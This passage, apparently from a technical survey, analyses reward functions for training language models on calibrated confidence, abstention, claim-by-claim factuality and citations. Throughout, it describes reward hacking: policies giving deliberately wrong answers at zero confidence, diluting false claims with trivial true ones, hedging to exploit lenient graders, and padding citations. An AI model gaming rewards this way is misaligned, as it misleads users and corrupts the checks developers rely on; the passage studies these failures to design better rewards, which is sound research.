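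Calibration error can also be low when a model's stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The correctness-only model nearly always claimed 85 to 100 per cent confidence, so it looked well calibrated on a commonsense test where it got about 90 per cent right. It is therefore useful to measure how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50 per cent is chance. On HotpotQA this figure was 50 per cent for the correctness-only model and 69 per cent for the Brier-trained one, which is useful but not impressive.

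In a later rerun, Lee and Lee (2026, *RL-ARC*) trained with the same reward on mathematics and found a larger loss of accuracy. Compared with the correctness reward, accuracy was two points lower for Qwen2.5-7B and seven points lower (52.1 against 59.5 per cent) for a Llama model. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) offers a possible reason. It proves that accuracy and calibration conflict while a model is overconfident. Calibration then requires less confidence, but if confident responses are more often right, making them rarer also lowers accuracy. The best policy has no such trade-off, but training has to reach that policy first.

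Lee and Lee's own method also requires the policy to state its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the policy is penalised if this differs from its confidence in the answer. When the answer is wrong, it is penalised for high confidence in its reasoning. The method recovered more than half of the Llama model's lost accuracy and improved calibration. But it isn't strictly proper. If both extra penalties had a weight of 1, a policy that is right 60 per cent of the time would earn the most reward by claiming 48 per cent confidence in its answer.

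### When a surely wrong answer pays

The other famous proper rule is the logarithmic score, which charges $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. With a point added for correctness, honest reporting earns on average

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The expected reward is 0.30 when $p$, the policy's chance of being right, is 0.8, but −0.31 when $p$ is 0.3. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the policy states zero confidence in it, so the policy earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer whenever $p$ is below about 0.65.

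A larger bonus doesn't remove the problem, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. When an answer has a 1 per cent chance of being right, the average penalty for reporting that chance honestly is 0.056, which is more than the 0.05 that even a five-point bonus adds on average.

Damani and colleagues showed this with a guessing game that allowed an invalid answer. The log-trained model gave the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while the Brier-trained model kept guessing and got 34 per cent right. But on HotpotQA, log training lowered accuracy by only a few points.

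Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find it on ordinary datasets. They call it *confidence reward hacking* and prove which rewards rule it out. Let a right answer earn $f(q)$ and a wrong one $g(q)$. The reward is safe if it meets three conditions:

- Honest confidence is optimal.
- $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence grows.
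- At a confidence near zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The log score breaks only the last condition. To see why that condition matters, let $W(p) = p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$ be the expected reward for honestly reporting confidence $p$. Its slope is $f(p) - g(p)$, because honest reporting is optimal and a tiny change in the stated confidence therefore has almost no effect on the expected reward. The slope is smallest at $p = 0$, so if it isn't negative there, an answer that is more likely to be correct never has a lower expected reward.

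Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward. The table shows the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two passages removed at random, and on the easiest third of their splits of DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

| Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Safe? | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $0$ | Yes, but ignores confidence | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
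| $1-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | Yes | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| $q$ | $q+\log(1-q)$ | Yes | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% |
| $1-2(1-q)^2$ | $-2q^2$ | No | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| $1+\log q$ | $\log(1-q)$ | No | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The fourth row is Damani and colleagues' reward with the Brier penalty doubled. Honest reporting then earns $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50 per cent, so giving up earns a higher reward on hard questions. The trained policies did give up, responding with answers like "Unknown" and a confidence of zero, and lost proportionally more accuracy on hard questions than on easy ones. When all the passages were present and the model got about 65 per cent right, neither unsafe reward did much damage.

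On DeepMath, the policy also stopped answering problems that it could have solved half the time, which resembles the collapse under abstention rewards. Writing "Unknown" below 50 per cent may therefore be more than sensible abstention.

The reward in the third row is safe even though its penalty for a confident error has no limit, because an unlimited penalty is only a problem when it falls on right answers. It still lost 20 points on DeepMath. This is consistent with the proof, which covers what the best policy would earn but not whether training will find that policy. To keep the log score, Tan and colleagues suggest giving it a weight of about 0.19 and clipping stated confidences to between 1/203 and 202/203. With that weight, accuracy held up even without clipping.

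### The overlap problem

Even the safe Brier reward gives a policy little incentive to improve its answers once the policy has learned to state low confidence. An answer stated with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, as the column of zeros in the first table shows. More generally, at a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one, which is 1.8 points at 90 per cent confidence but 0.1 at 5 per cent.

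Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that searching for information before answering made models more confident in their wrong answers, perhaps because a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it helps. Running code had the opposite effect, possibly because code sometimes fails with an error message.

Training a 3-billion-parameter search agent with the Brier reward cut its calibration error on NaturalQuestions from 0.53 to 0.09, but also cut its accuracy from 43 to 22 per cent. The agent's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones 94 per cent of the time, as one would expect if it had stopped attempting many questions and reported zero confidence on them.

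Their remedy is a *margin-separated* reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. With this reward, the agent's accuracy on NaturalQuestions was 45.5 per cent, slightly better than with the correctness reward, and its calibration error was 0.30. The agent therefore kept its accuracy with this margin but lost much of the gain in calibration.

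The two weights need care. The policy earns most by stating

$$q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2(1-p)},$$

which equals $p$ only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. If $\beta_2$ is twice $\beta_1$, a policy that is right 60 per cent of the time should claim 43. And with equal weights the reward is nothing new: up to scale, it is Damani and colleagues' reward with the Brier penalty multiplied by $\beta/(1+\beta)$. Xuan and colleagues also tested that simpler version with a multiplier of one-third, and it came within a point or so of the margin-separated reward for this agent on NaturalQuestions (44.5 per cent accuracy, 0.31 error). Reducing the Brier penalty is probably all that most developers need.

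### How GRPO creates overconfidence

A proper scoring rule can still produce an overconfident model if GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose every response in a group gives the same answer, answers of this kind are right 80 per cent of the time, and the stated confidences cluster around 80 per cent. Under the Brier reward, the group's rewards spread four times as widely when the answer is wrong as when it is right. Dividing by the spread therefore cuts the weight of wrong answers, relative to right ones, to a quarter of what it should be. Training then pushes confidence towards odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, instead of the correct 4 to 1. As confidence rises towards 94 per cent, the imbalance grows and the target moves towards 100 per cent.

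*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed this with a model that predicted the results of gene-editing experiments. Calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division, while accuracy was almost the same. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes, where the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes. Damani and colleagues had removed the division, and anyone copying their reward should do the same.

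### Averaging over risk thresholds

The same reward also follows from the penalties in the previous section. With a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for an error, a policy should answer only if its confidence is at least $t$. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first put a random $t$ in each prompt and trained with the matching penalty. This didn't work, as the policy refused about equally often at every $t$, even at $t = 0$, where errors carry no penalty.

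They then had the policy answer every question and state a confidence $q$, and worked out what it would have earned at every threshold if it had answered whenever $q \ge t$. To keep the rewards bounded, they rescaled them to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t - 1$ for abstaining, which leaves the threshold unchanged. The average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

$$2c\int_0^q dt + 2\int_q^1 t\,dt - 1 = 2cq - q^2 = c - (q-c)^2.$$

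This is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward, so their reward suits a developer who doesn't know how cautious users will want the model to be and treats every threshold as equally likely. Weighting some thresholds more heavily gives other rewards. Tan and colleagues prove that these are all safe as long as the weights are continuous, are never negative, and have a running total that stays finite.

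Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard problems. It gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 90 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent after ordinary training and 71 per cent for GPT-5, which solved far more of the problems. Accuracy didn't suffer. On obscure factual questions, which the training hadn't covered, a smoothed version of the calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, but the model got only 6 per cent of these questions right, so its confidence was still far too high.

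### From confidence to abstention

A deployer can now apply the threshold from the previous section, $L/(1+L)$, to the stated confidence $q$. The product shows an answer when $q$ reaches the threshold and otherwise shows "I don't know". At 60 per cent confidence, the answer "1984" would appear in a trivia game with a threshold of 50 per cent but not in a reference work with a threshold of 90 per cent.

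Wu and colleagues suggest two checks: the answers shown should be right more often than the threshold, and the answers withheld should be right less often. Both can fail badly on unfamiliar material. When Damani and colleagues' model, which was rewarded only for correctness, reported 80 to 90 per cent confidence on unfamiliar tasks, it was right only about 30 per cent of the time. A safer method is to grade a few hundred answers from the actual product and find the stated confidence above which accuracy is high enough. This works even if stated confidence is inflated, provided that it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

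### What a single number leaves out

All these rewards assume a single answer that is either right or wrong. A page of prose may contain thirty claims, and a reader can't tell from one confidence score which of them to doubt. Wu and colleagues had their model attach a confidence to each step of a mathematical solution, and combined these into one number to compare with the final result. Multiplying the confidences worked poorly for individual steps, because ten steps at an overconfident 80 per cent multiply to a reasonable-looking 11 per cent. Taking the lowest confidence worked better, because the policy then had to identify a weak step. Both methods need a final result to check, which a biography doesn't have.

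The rewards also don't depend on the answer's wording, so a policy could state "1984" as fact while putting 60 per cent in a field that the user never sees. To reward a hedge such as "probably 1984", a developer would have to decide what probability "probably" stands for and check that the text matches the number.

A proper score also does not protect against a lenient grader. If the grader accepts any answer that contains the right year, the policy can write "1984, or possibly 1983" and state 100 per cent confidence. Its average reward rises from 0.36 to 1, and it looks perfectly calibrated because the reward compares its stated confidence only with the grader's verdict. Similarly, if a grader wrongly rejects a fifth of right answers, a policy that is always right would learn to state 80 per cent confidence.

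A grader looking for 1984 would mark answer D wrong. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a policy that lacks the information should say so with full confidence or guess with a confidence near zero.

When a question is about a future event, a developer can wait for the outcome before scoring the model's answer. Ye and colleagues trained a model to search the news and forecast 1,028 events that had been resolved only after the model's release, scoring each forecast against what happened. On later events, its accuracy rose from 41.6 to 50.5 per cent. Its multi-outcome Brier score, for which lower is better, fell from 0.73 to 0.63, compared with 0.77 for spreading the probability evenly. Waiting won't help with a question about what caused the 1983 coup, because no future event will settle it.

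## Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography or an explanation of a disease can contain dozens of claims, often a mix of true and false ones. A single right-or-wrong mark for the whole answer discards most of this detail, so developers often check each claim separately and turn the counts of true and false claims into a reward. They took the method from model evaluation. FActScore (2023) graded biographies against Wikipedia, and VeriScore (2024) extended the idea to other subjects by searching the web.

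### From prose to counts

Answer B from the Burkina Faso example is short, but it is long enough to show the procedure.

1. A language model, the *extractor*, rewrites the answer as self-contained claims. B contains four: Upper Volta became Burkina Faso in 1983, Sankara took power in 1983, Sankara gave the country its new name, and the name means "land of upright people".
2. A search engine or document index finds passages that bear on each claim.
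3. A grader reads each claim with its passages and decides whether they support it. It should reject the first claim and accept the other three.
4. A program counts the supported claims, $S$, and all the claims, $T$. Here $S = 3$ and $T = 4$. The ratio $S/T$ is the *factual precision*, in this case 75 per cent.

The passages come from the grader's own search, not from the answer's citations, which need a separate check.

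A score of 75 per cent is too high for an answer that gets the year wrong when the user asked for the year. The score is that high because counting all claims equally gives the translation of the country's name as much weight as the date.

### Why precision alone is a poor reward

Suppose a policy could make ten claims about a person, and its chance of being right ranges from 99 per cent on the first to 50 per cent on the last. Its expected precision is the average of these chances over the claims it includes, so it maximises expected precision by stating only the first. It could also replace informative claims with trivial ones, such as "Sankara was a political leader", which will nearly always pass.

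An extra claim raises an answer's expected precision when the claim's chance of being true is higher than the answer's current precision. No extra claim can help an answer that has no errors. But if half the claims in an answer are false, adding any claim that is more likely true than false improves the expected score, even if the claim is irrelevant. For example, adding twenty true but trivial claims to an answer with three false claims out of ten reduces its error rate from 30 per cent to 10 per cent without fixing any of the errors.

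*Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese medical model, warns that penalizing the share of false claims can lead a policy to dilute its errors with correct but low-value statements, and that a strict penalty can lead it to write less.

Rewarding the number of true claims discourages short answers but encourages irrelevant ones. For example, in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked an early model who Leon Wildes was. The answer was that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, followed by a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

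### Precision, detail and relevance

The Meta team's reward has a separate term for each quality. If $y$ is the policy's answer and $y_{\text{ref}}$ is an answer from the original model, then

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second rewards detail, with diminishing returns. The third adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the policy's answer to the reference answer. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

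Even with $\lambda = 0$, the added 1 makes the reward favour longer answers when precision is equal, as Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* One true claim out of one scores 0.5, five out of five score 0.83, and forty out of forty score 0.98. This can rank a very short correct answer below a longer one that contains an error. Answer A, the bare "1984", scores 1/2, while B, with three true claims and the wrong year, scores 3/5.

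Chen and colleagues generated 7,000 factual questions of the kind people might ask. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 of them to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question. They used the other 4,000 for GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, sampling four answers per question. A 70-billion-parameter model extracted the claims and checked them against Google results. The original VeriScore software took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training, but running its steps in parallel reduced this to under five seconds. For the relevance term, they used the original 8-billion-parameter model as the judge.

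They then tested the trained model on six sets of questions, and the table shows the averages. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | True claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
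| Precision, detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision term alone made answers less relevant but not less detailed, perhaps because of the added 1. Adding the detail term without the relevance term produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate, because the policy filled its answers with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Choosing a model only by precision and the number of true claims would have led to this one.

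The relevance term fixed most of this but lowered precision by about 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues' main model therefore uses precision and relevance and sets the weight on detail to zero. When they trained directly on pairs of answers that differed in precision, the model reached nearly the same precision, 67.8 per cent, but a win rate of only 37.8 per cent.

These gains were measured only with automatic checks. Both training and evaluation used versions of VeriScore, though with different checking models. Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the gains in a run with a tenth of the training steps.

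### A padding example

With a detail weight of 0.1, the reward can be higher for an answer with forty claims, six of them false, than for one with five claims, all true.

| | 5 true, 0 false | 34 true, 6 false |
|---|---|---|
| Precision term, $S/(T+1)$ | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Detail term, $0.1 \times \log(1+S)$ | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Total without relevance | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Total after a charge of 0.05 per false claim | 1.01 | 0.88 |

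The precision terms are almost equal, so the difference in detail determines which answer scores higher. Even if the judge prefers only the short answer, the relevance bonus of 0.1 raises its total to 1.11, which is still below the long answer's. With a detail weight of 0.01, the totals before the bonus are 0.85 and 0.86, so the bonus puts the short answer first. This fits the experiment, where the win rate fell below 50 per cent only at the larger weight.

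A false claim also lowers the reward less in a long answer. Adding one to the five true claims lowers the precision term by 0.12, but adding one to the forty lowers it by only 0.02. The wrong-answer penalty from short questions can be applied to each false claim as a fixed deduction, which does not shrink as the answer gets longer. Any deduction above about 0.03 gives the short answer the higher reward. With a deduction of 0.05, adding a claim to the long answer increases the expected reward only if the claim has at least a 91 per cent chance of being true, compared with 74 per cent without the deduction.

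Chen and colleagues' reward does not include this penalty, and they did not test one. The penalty would not discourage padding an answer with true but irrelevant claims. Forty true claims would score 1.35 even if thirty-five of them were irrelevant. It would also apply to true claims that the grader wrongly rejects, which is more of a risk for long answers on obscure subjects.

*Baichuan-M3* merges claims that have nearly the same meaning, so that repeating a true statement no longer dilutes an error. It also weights each claim by its importance and applies the penalty for false claims only to answers that do well on a medical rubric. The evidence contradicted 2.5 per cent of the model's claims, compared with 4.7 per cent for a version trained without the penalty, but its score on a medical benchmark was slightly lower, at 65.1 compared with 66.2.

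However, the importance weight measures how closely a claim resembles some sentence in the answer, not how much the claim matters to the question. A trivial claim that has its own sentence would therefore get a high weight.

### Checking against what the model already knows

A count of true claims doesn't show which facts are missing. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this by building a checklist for each question before training.

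One method samples eight answers from the base model, extracts their claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist. The method also uses the supported and refuted claims to train a small *truthfulness model*, which scores any claim from 0 to 1 without searching for evidence.

During training, a grader marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the policy's answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. With $N_c$, $N_x$ and $N_m$ for the three counts, the main rewards are

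$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{N_c}{N_c+N_x+N_m}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{N_c}{N_c+N_x},$$

and $R_{\text{truth}}$, the average truthfulness score of all the claims in the answer. Li and colleagues settled on weights of ¼, ¼ and ½. They added smaller terms for general quality, format and excessive length.

The table shows why they needed both the checklist and the truthfulness model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with different weights. Precision and recall are from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1. The win rates are from LongFact, another set of questions with long answers.

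| Rewards | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8% |
| Both | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% |

The truthfulness reward alone led to cautious answers, as expected from rewarding precision, although recall did not fall on LongFact. This reward is a plain average, without the added 1 that favours longer answers in Chen and colleagues' reward. The win rates above 90 per cent are less impressive than they look, because they are against a pretrained model not yet trained as an assistant.

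With these weights, an answer that covers little can still score almost as high as a fuller one. Suppose an answer gets six of ten checklist items right, contradicts one and leaves out three, and its claims have an average truthfulness score of 0.8. Its three main terms add up to 0.76. An answer that gets one item right, leaves out the other nine and has a truthfulness score of 0.95 gets 0.75.

This reward can detect when an answer omits a fact that the base model gave in its eight samples. If the checklist for Leon Wildes included the fact that he represented John Lennon, an answer that discussed immigration law instead would lose marks for omitting it. The reward can't detect the omission of facts that appeared in none of the samples. A fact that the base model mentions in one answer out of ten has only a 57 per cent chance of appearing in at least one of the eight. The checklist also doesn't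 penalise padding with true statements, which only the smaller reward terms for quality and length discourage.

Because the truthfulness model doesn't look anything up during training, it may accept a plausible made-up claim or reject an obscure true one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the base model's knowledge can reinforce its mistakes, though the Wikipedia check reduces this risk. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't teach new facts. But the truthfulness model scores an answer in about two seconds, compared with more than ten for methods that search.

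### All or nothing, with a charge for thin answers

Giving no credit to an answer that contains an error also stops padding from hiding the error. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give an answer a reward of 1 if a grader finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The grader reads the whole answer at once, so this method needs no extractor.

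An experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compared an all-or-nothing reward with one based on the share of supported claims. Under the claim-based reward, the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2 as it learned to write irrelevant or trivially true statements. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the score was 53.9. On biographies, the all-or-nothing reward cut the number of claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in incorrect claims. When the KL penalty was too weak, however, the model wrote very short answers that contained little to contradict.

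Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar reward and try to prevent short answers with a direct charge:

$$R = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}}.$$

Here $f_{\text{claim}}$ is 1 if reference documents support every claim in the answer and 0 otherwise, and $p_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer has problems such as garbled text. The *information-density penalty*, $p_{\text{density}}$, penalizes answers for lacking extra detail, although its name might suggest that it penalizes padding. A grader sets it to 1 for an answer that is sufficient but has no extra detail, 0.5 for one with some relevant additions, and 0 for one that is rich and comprehensive.

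A penalty of 0.2 for thin answers is small when a single error loses a full point. Suppose each claim has an independent 98 per cent chance of being true. A thin answer with five claims has a 90 per cent chance of being entirely true and scores 0.70 on average after the penalty. A rich answer with twenty claims has a 67 per cent chance of being entirely true and scores 0.67 on average. The rich answer scores higher only if each claim has more than about a 98.4 per cent chance of being true.

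Answers became shorter in Wang and colleagues' experiments. In one version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average number of claims fell from 22.6 to 14.7 on LongFact and from 16.6 to 8.0 on biographies. The share of biographies without a false claim rose from 5 to 44 per cent. Some of this improvement came from refusals. The trained models declined about 30 per cent of the biography questions, and an answer with no claims counted as correct. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the number of claims relative to the original model. With this reward, answers got longer late in training, but accuracy was the lowest of the methods they compared.

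Because the density grader compares the answer with reference documents, it can detect a thin answer even when the base model couldn't have supplied the missing facts. But it gives one coarse score and doesn't identify which facts are missing. It may also give padded answers high scores. The claim check, by contrast, can be too strict. Its instructions forbid outside knowledge and require the grader to treat a statement as unsupported unless the reference clearly backs it. An otherwise good answer can therefore lose the whole point for including one true fact that isn't in the reference.

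### Errors in extraction and checking

Rewards that count claims depend on the extractor. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives three tests for an extractor: the original text should imply each claim, the claims should cover everything checkable in the text, and each claim should keep the context that affects whether it is true. "He renamed it the following year" can't be checked without knowing who, what and when. An extractor that turns "probably 1984" into "the name changed in 1984" removes a hedge that the policy was right to include. The paper's extractor flags sentences that remain ambiguous in context, and 99 per cent of the claims it extracted were implied by the original text.

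Vague claims can pass all three tests. "Sankara had a lasting influence on his country" follows from an answer that contains it, makes sense without context and is easy to support. A policy that replaces dates and figures with such sentences will raise its precision score while telling the user less.

Extraction is also unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. GRPO amplifies this noise when the answers in a group are equally good, because it divides by the spread of their rewards.

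Retrieval errors mostly cause true claims to be marked as unsupported, because VeriScore treats a claim without supporting evidence the same as a false one. Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. The team also found that checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results lowered the precision of long answers by about 20 points.

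A grader that looks only for contradictions, like the one Chen, Asai and colleagues use, doesn't penalise true claims when it finds no evidence for them, but it can pass an invented detail that no retrieved document mentions. Reusing stored verdicts saves time but adds another kind of error. *Baichuan-M3* reused verdicts for claims with similar wording. This cut searches by about 85 per cent, but two claims about different doses of a drug could be treated as the same.

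Relevance is hard to judge claim by claim. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, about two-fifths of long answers contained true claims that didn't address the question, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward rose with the number of such claims. Amatya's team tried filtering out irrelevant claims, but their filter was too strict. Among claims on which their two annotators agreed, the filter was correct for 99 per cent of those it kept but only 55 per cent of those it removed.

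### True claims that mislead

An answer can consist entirely of true, relevant claims and still leave the reader with a false belief. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes fabrication, omission, and true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. Counting claims addresses only fabrication. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, notes that readers can infer more than a sound claim supports, and that splitting a text into true statements may lose what the whole text implied.

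Zheng, Lapata and Pan tested this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025). They had a language model retell the events from summaries of books and television episodes in a different order, so that the new sequence suggested false causes. In one example, a man's violence leads to a breakup, after which the woman goes out with someone else. The altered version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

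They then measured how often an evaluator scored the faithful version above the misleading one. FActScore did so 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The best evaluator, GPT-4o mini reading the whole text at once, reached 64 per cent. Checking the order of events as well as the individual facts worked better than the other claim-by-claim methods, but it only helps with this kind of distortion.

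Omission is harder to detect because the answer contains no false statement or sequence. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, defines a misleading omission as a selectively incomplete response that creates a material false impression. Suppose someone asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with their blood thinner, and the answer gives ten true facts about the painkiller but doesn't mention that the combination can cause serious bleeding. The answer's precision is 100 per cent because all ten claims are true. A checklist would catch the omission only if it included the warning, and an automatically built checklist might not include it if the base model also tends to leave it out.

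## Rewarding citations

Claim-by-claim scoring relies on passages that the grader finds for itself, and the reader never sees them. Citations are meant to let readers check an answer for themselves. A reward for good citations could pay for any of five things, depending on which of these questions it is built around:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it support the claim?
3. Is it reliable?
4. Did the answer depend on it, or did the policy add it to an answer that it would have given anyway?
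5. Did the claim need a citation at all?

In the Burkina Faso example, answer B cites a real passage for a claim that needs a source, but it fails on the second question.

### Early attempts: WebGPT and GopherCite

OpenAI's WebGPT was one of the first models trained to cite sources. To build it, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser with commands for searching, following links and quoting. When the model quoted a page, an extract was saved with the page's title and domain name, and the model wrote its answer from these extracts. The references were mainly for the labellers, who could check an answer against them instead of doing their own research.

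Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT's reward model only on labellers' overall choices between two answers, so no part of the reward was specific to citations, although they told labellers to look for relevant, coherent answers with trustworthy references. They then applied best-of-64 selection to the largest model's answers. In 56 per cent of comparisons, people preferred the selected answers to ones that human demonstrators had written with the same browser. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, 75 per cent of the answers were true, but only 54 per cent were both true and informative.

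A labeller's overall choice doesn't show whether they read the references. One randomly chosen WebGPT answer, about why some words count as swearing, has five references but cites only two, both extracts from the same radio station's page.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that had to quote its source. The researchers could constrain its output so that every quotation matched a retrieved document exactly. Raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The reward model learned to predict both these marks and the raters' preferences.

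Raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported on 80 per cent of a set of factual questions and 67 per cent of a set of requests for explanations. When the model declined to answer the one-third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90 and 80 per cent.

Menick and colleagues also warned that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false. They demonstrated this on TruthfulQA and found that GopherCite could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. The system did not filter untrustworthy sites out of its Google Search results.

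GopherCite's quotations did not show why the model had given its answers. It wrote each answer and then chose a quotation to go with it. It had already read the documents, so the answer may well have come from them, but the training rewarded agreement between answer and quotation regardless of where the answer came from.

### DR Tulu's citation reward

More recent rewards score citations separately. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trains an open research agent with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and scientific papers and then writes a report. The agent's main reward comes from rubrics that change during training, but it also receives a citation reward. It marks each cited claim with the identifiers of one or more retrieved snippets.

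1. Split the answer into claims, and note which identifiers each claim cites, if any.
2. Calculate $V$, the share of the cited identifiers that match a snippet the search tools really returned. If the answer cites nothing, $V = 0$.
3. For each cited claim, join its snippets together and have a grader rate their support, $s$, as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none).
4. For each uncited claim, have the grader decide whether it needed a citation. If it did, $s = 0$. If it didn't, $s = 1$.
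5. Set the precision, $p$, to 1 if a claim's snippets are relevant to it and to 0 if they are not. Uncited claims get 1.
6. Combine support and precision into a mark for each claim, and average the marks over all the claims to get $F$.

The mark for a claim and the final reward are

$$f = \frac{2sp}{s+p}, \qquad R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,F + 0.4\,V,$$

with $f = 0$ when $s$ and $p$ are both zero.

The precision term has almost no effect. If the snippets give no support, $f$ is 0 regardless of $p$. If they give some support, they must be relevant, so $p$ is 1 unless the grader's judgments are inconsistent. In practice, a cited claim gets 1, 2/3 or 0. Because the grader judges a claim's snippets joined together, a claim with one good source and five irrelevant ones can still get a score of 1.

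Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, adapted this reward for another 8-billion-parameter agent. They kept the weight of 0.6 for support but replaced $V$, which has the other 0.4, with

$$R_{\text{format}} = v\,m\,(0.7 + 0.1\,d + 0.2\,n).$$

Here $v$ is the share of valid identifiers, and $m$ is the share of cited claims that aren't trivially short. The term $d$ measures how widely and evenly the citations are spread through the answer, and $n$ is the number of different valid sources divided by six, capped at 1. An answer therefore needs six sources to get the full 0.4, even if one source is enough to answer the question.

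The grader's instructions are also lenient. A statement counts as "fully supported" if the snippet contains most of its information, and as "partially supported" even if a small part of it contradicts the snippet. If B claims that "Upper Volta became Burkina Faso in 1983, when Thomas Sankara took power", a grader could give the claim partial credit for the coup, although the user asked only about the name.

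### What irrelevant sources earn

Suppose an answer makes four claims that all need sources. Two cite real snippets that fully support them, and the table shows the rewards for different ways of handling the other two. Every citation points to a different source, and the DeepRubric column leaves out the small reward for spread, which adds at most 0.04.

| The other two claims | Average mark, $F$ | DR Tulu reward | DeepRubric reward |
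|---|---|---|---|
| Cite sources that support them | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Cite nothing | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Cite real but irrelevant sources | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Cite invented identifiers | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Removed from the answer | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

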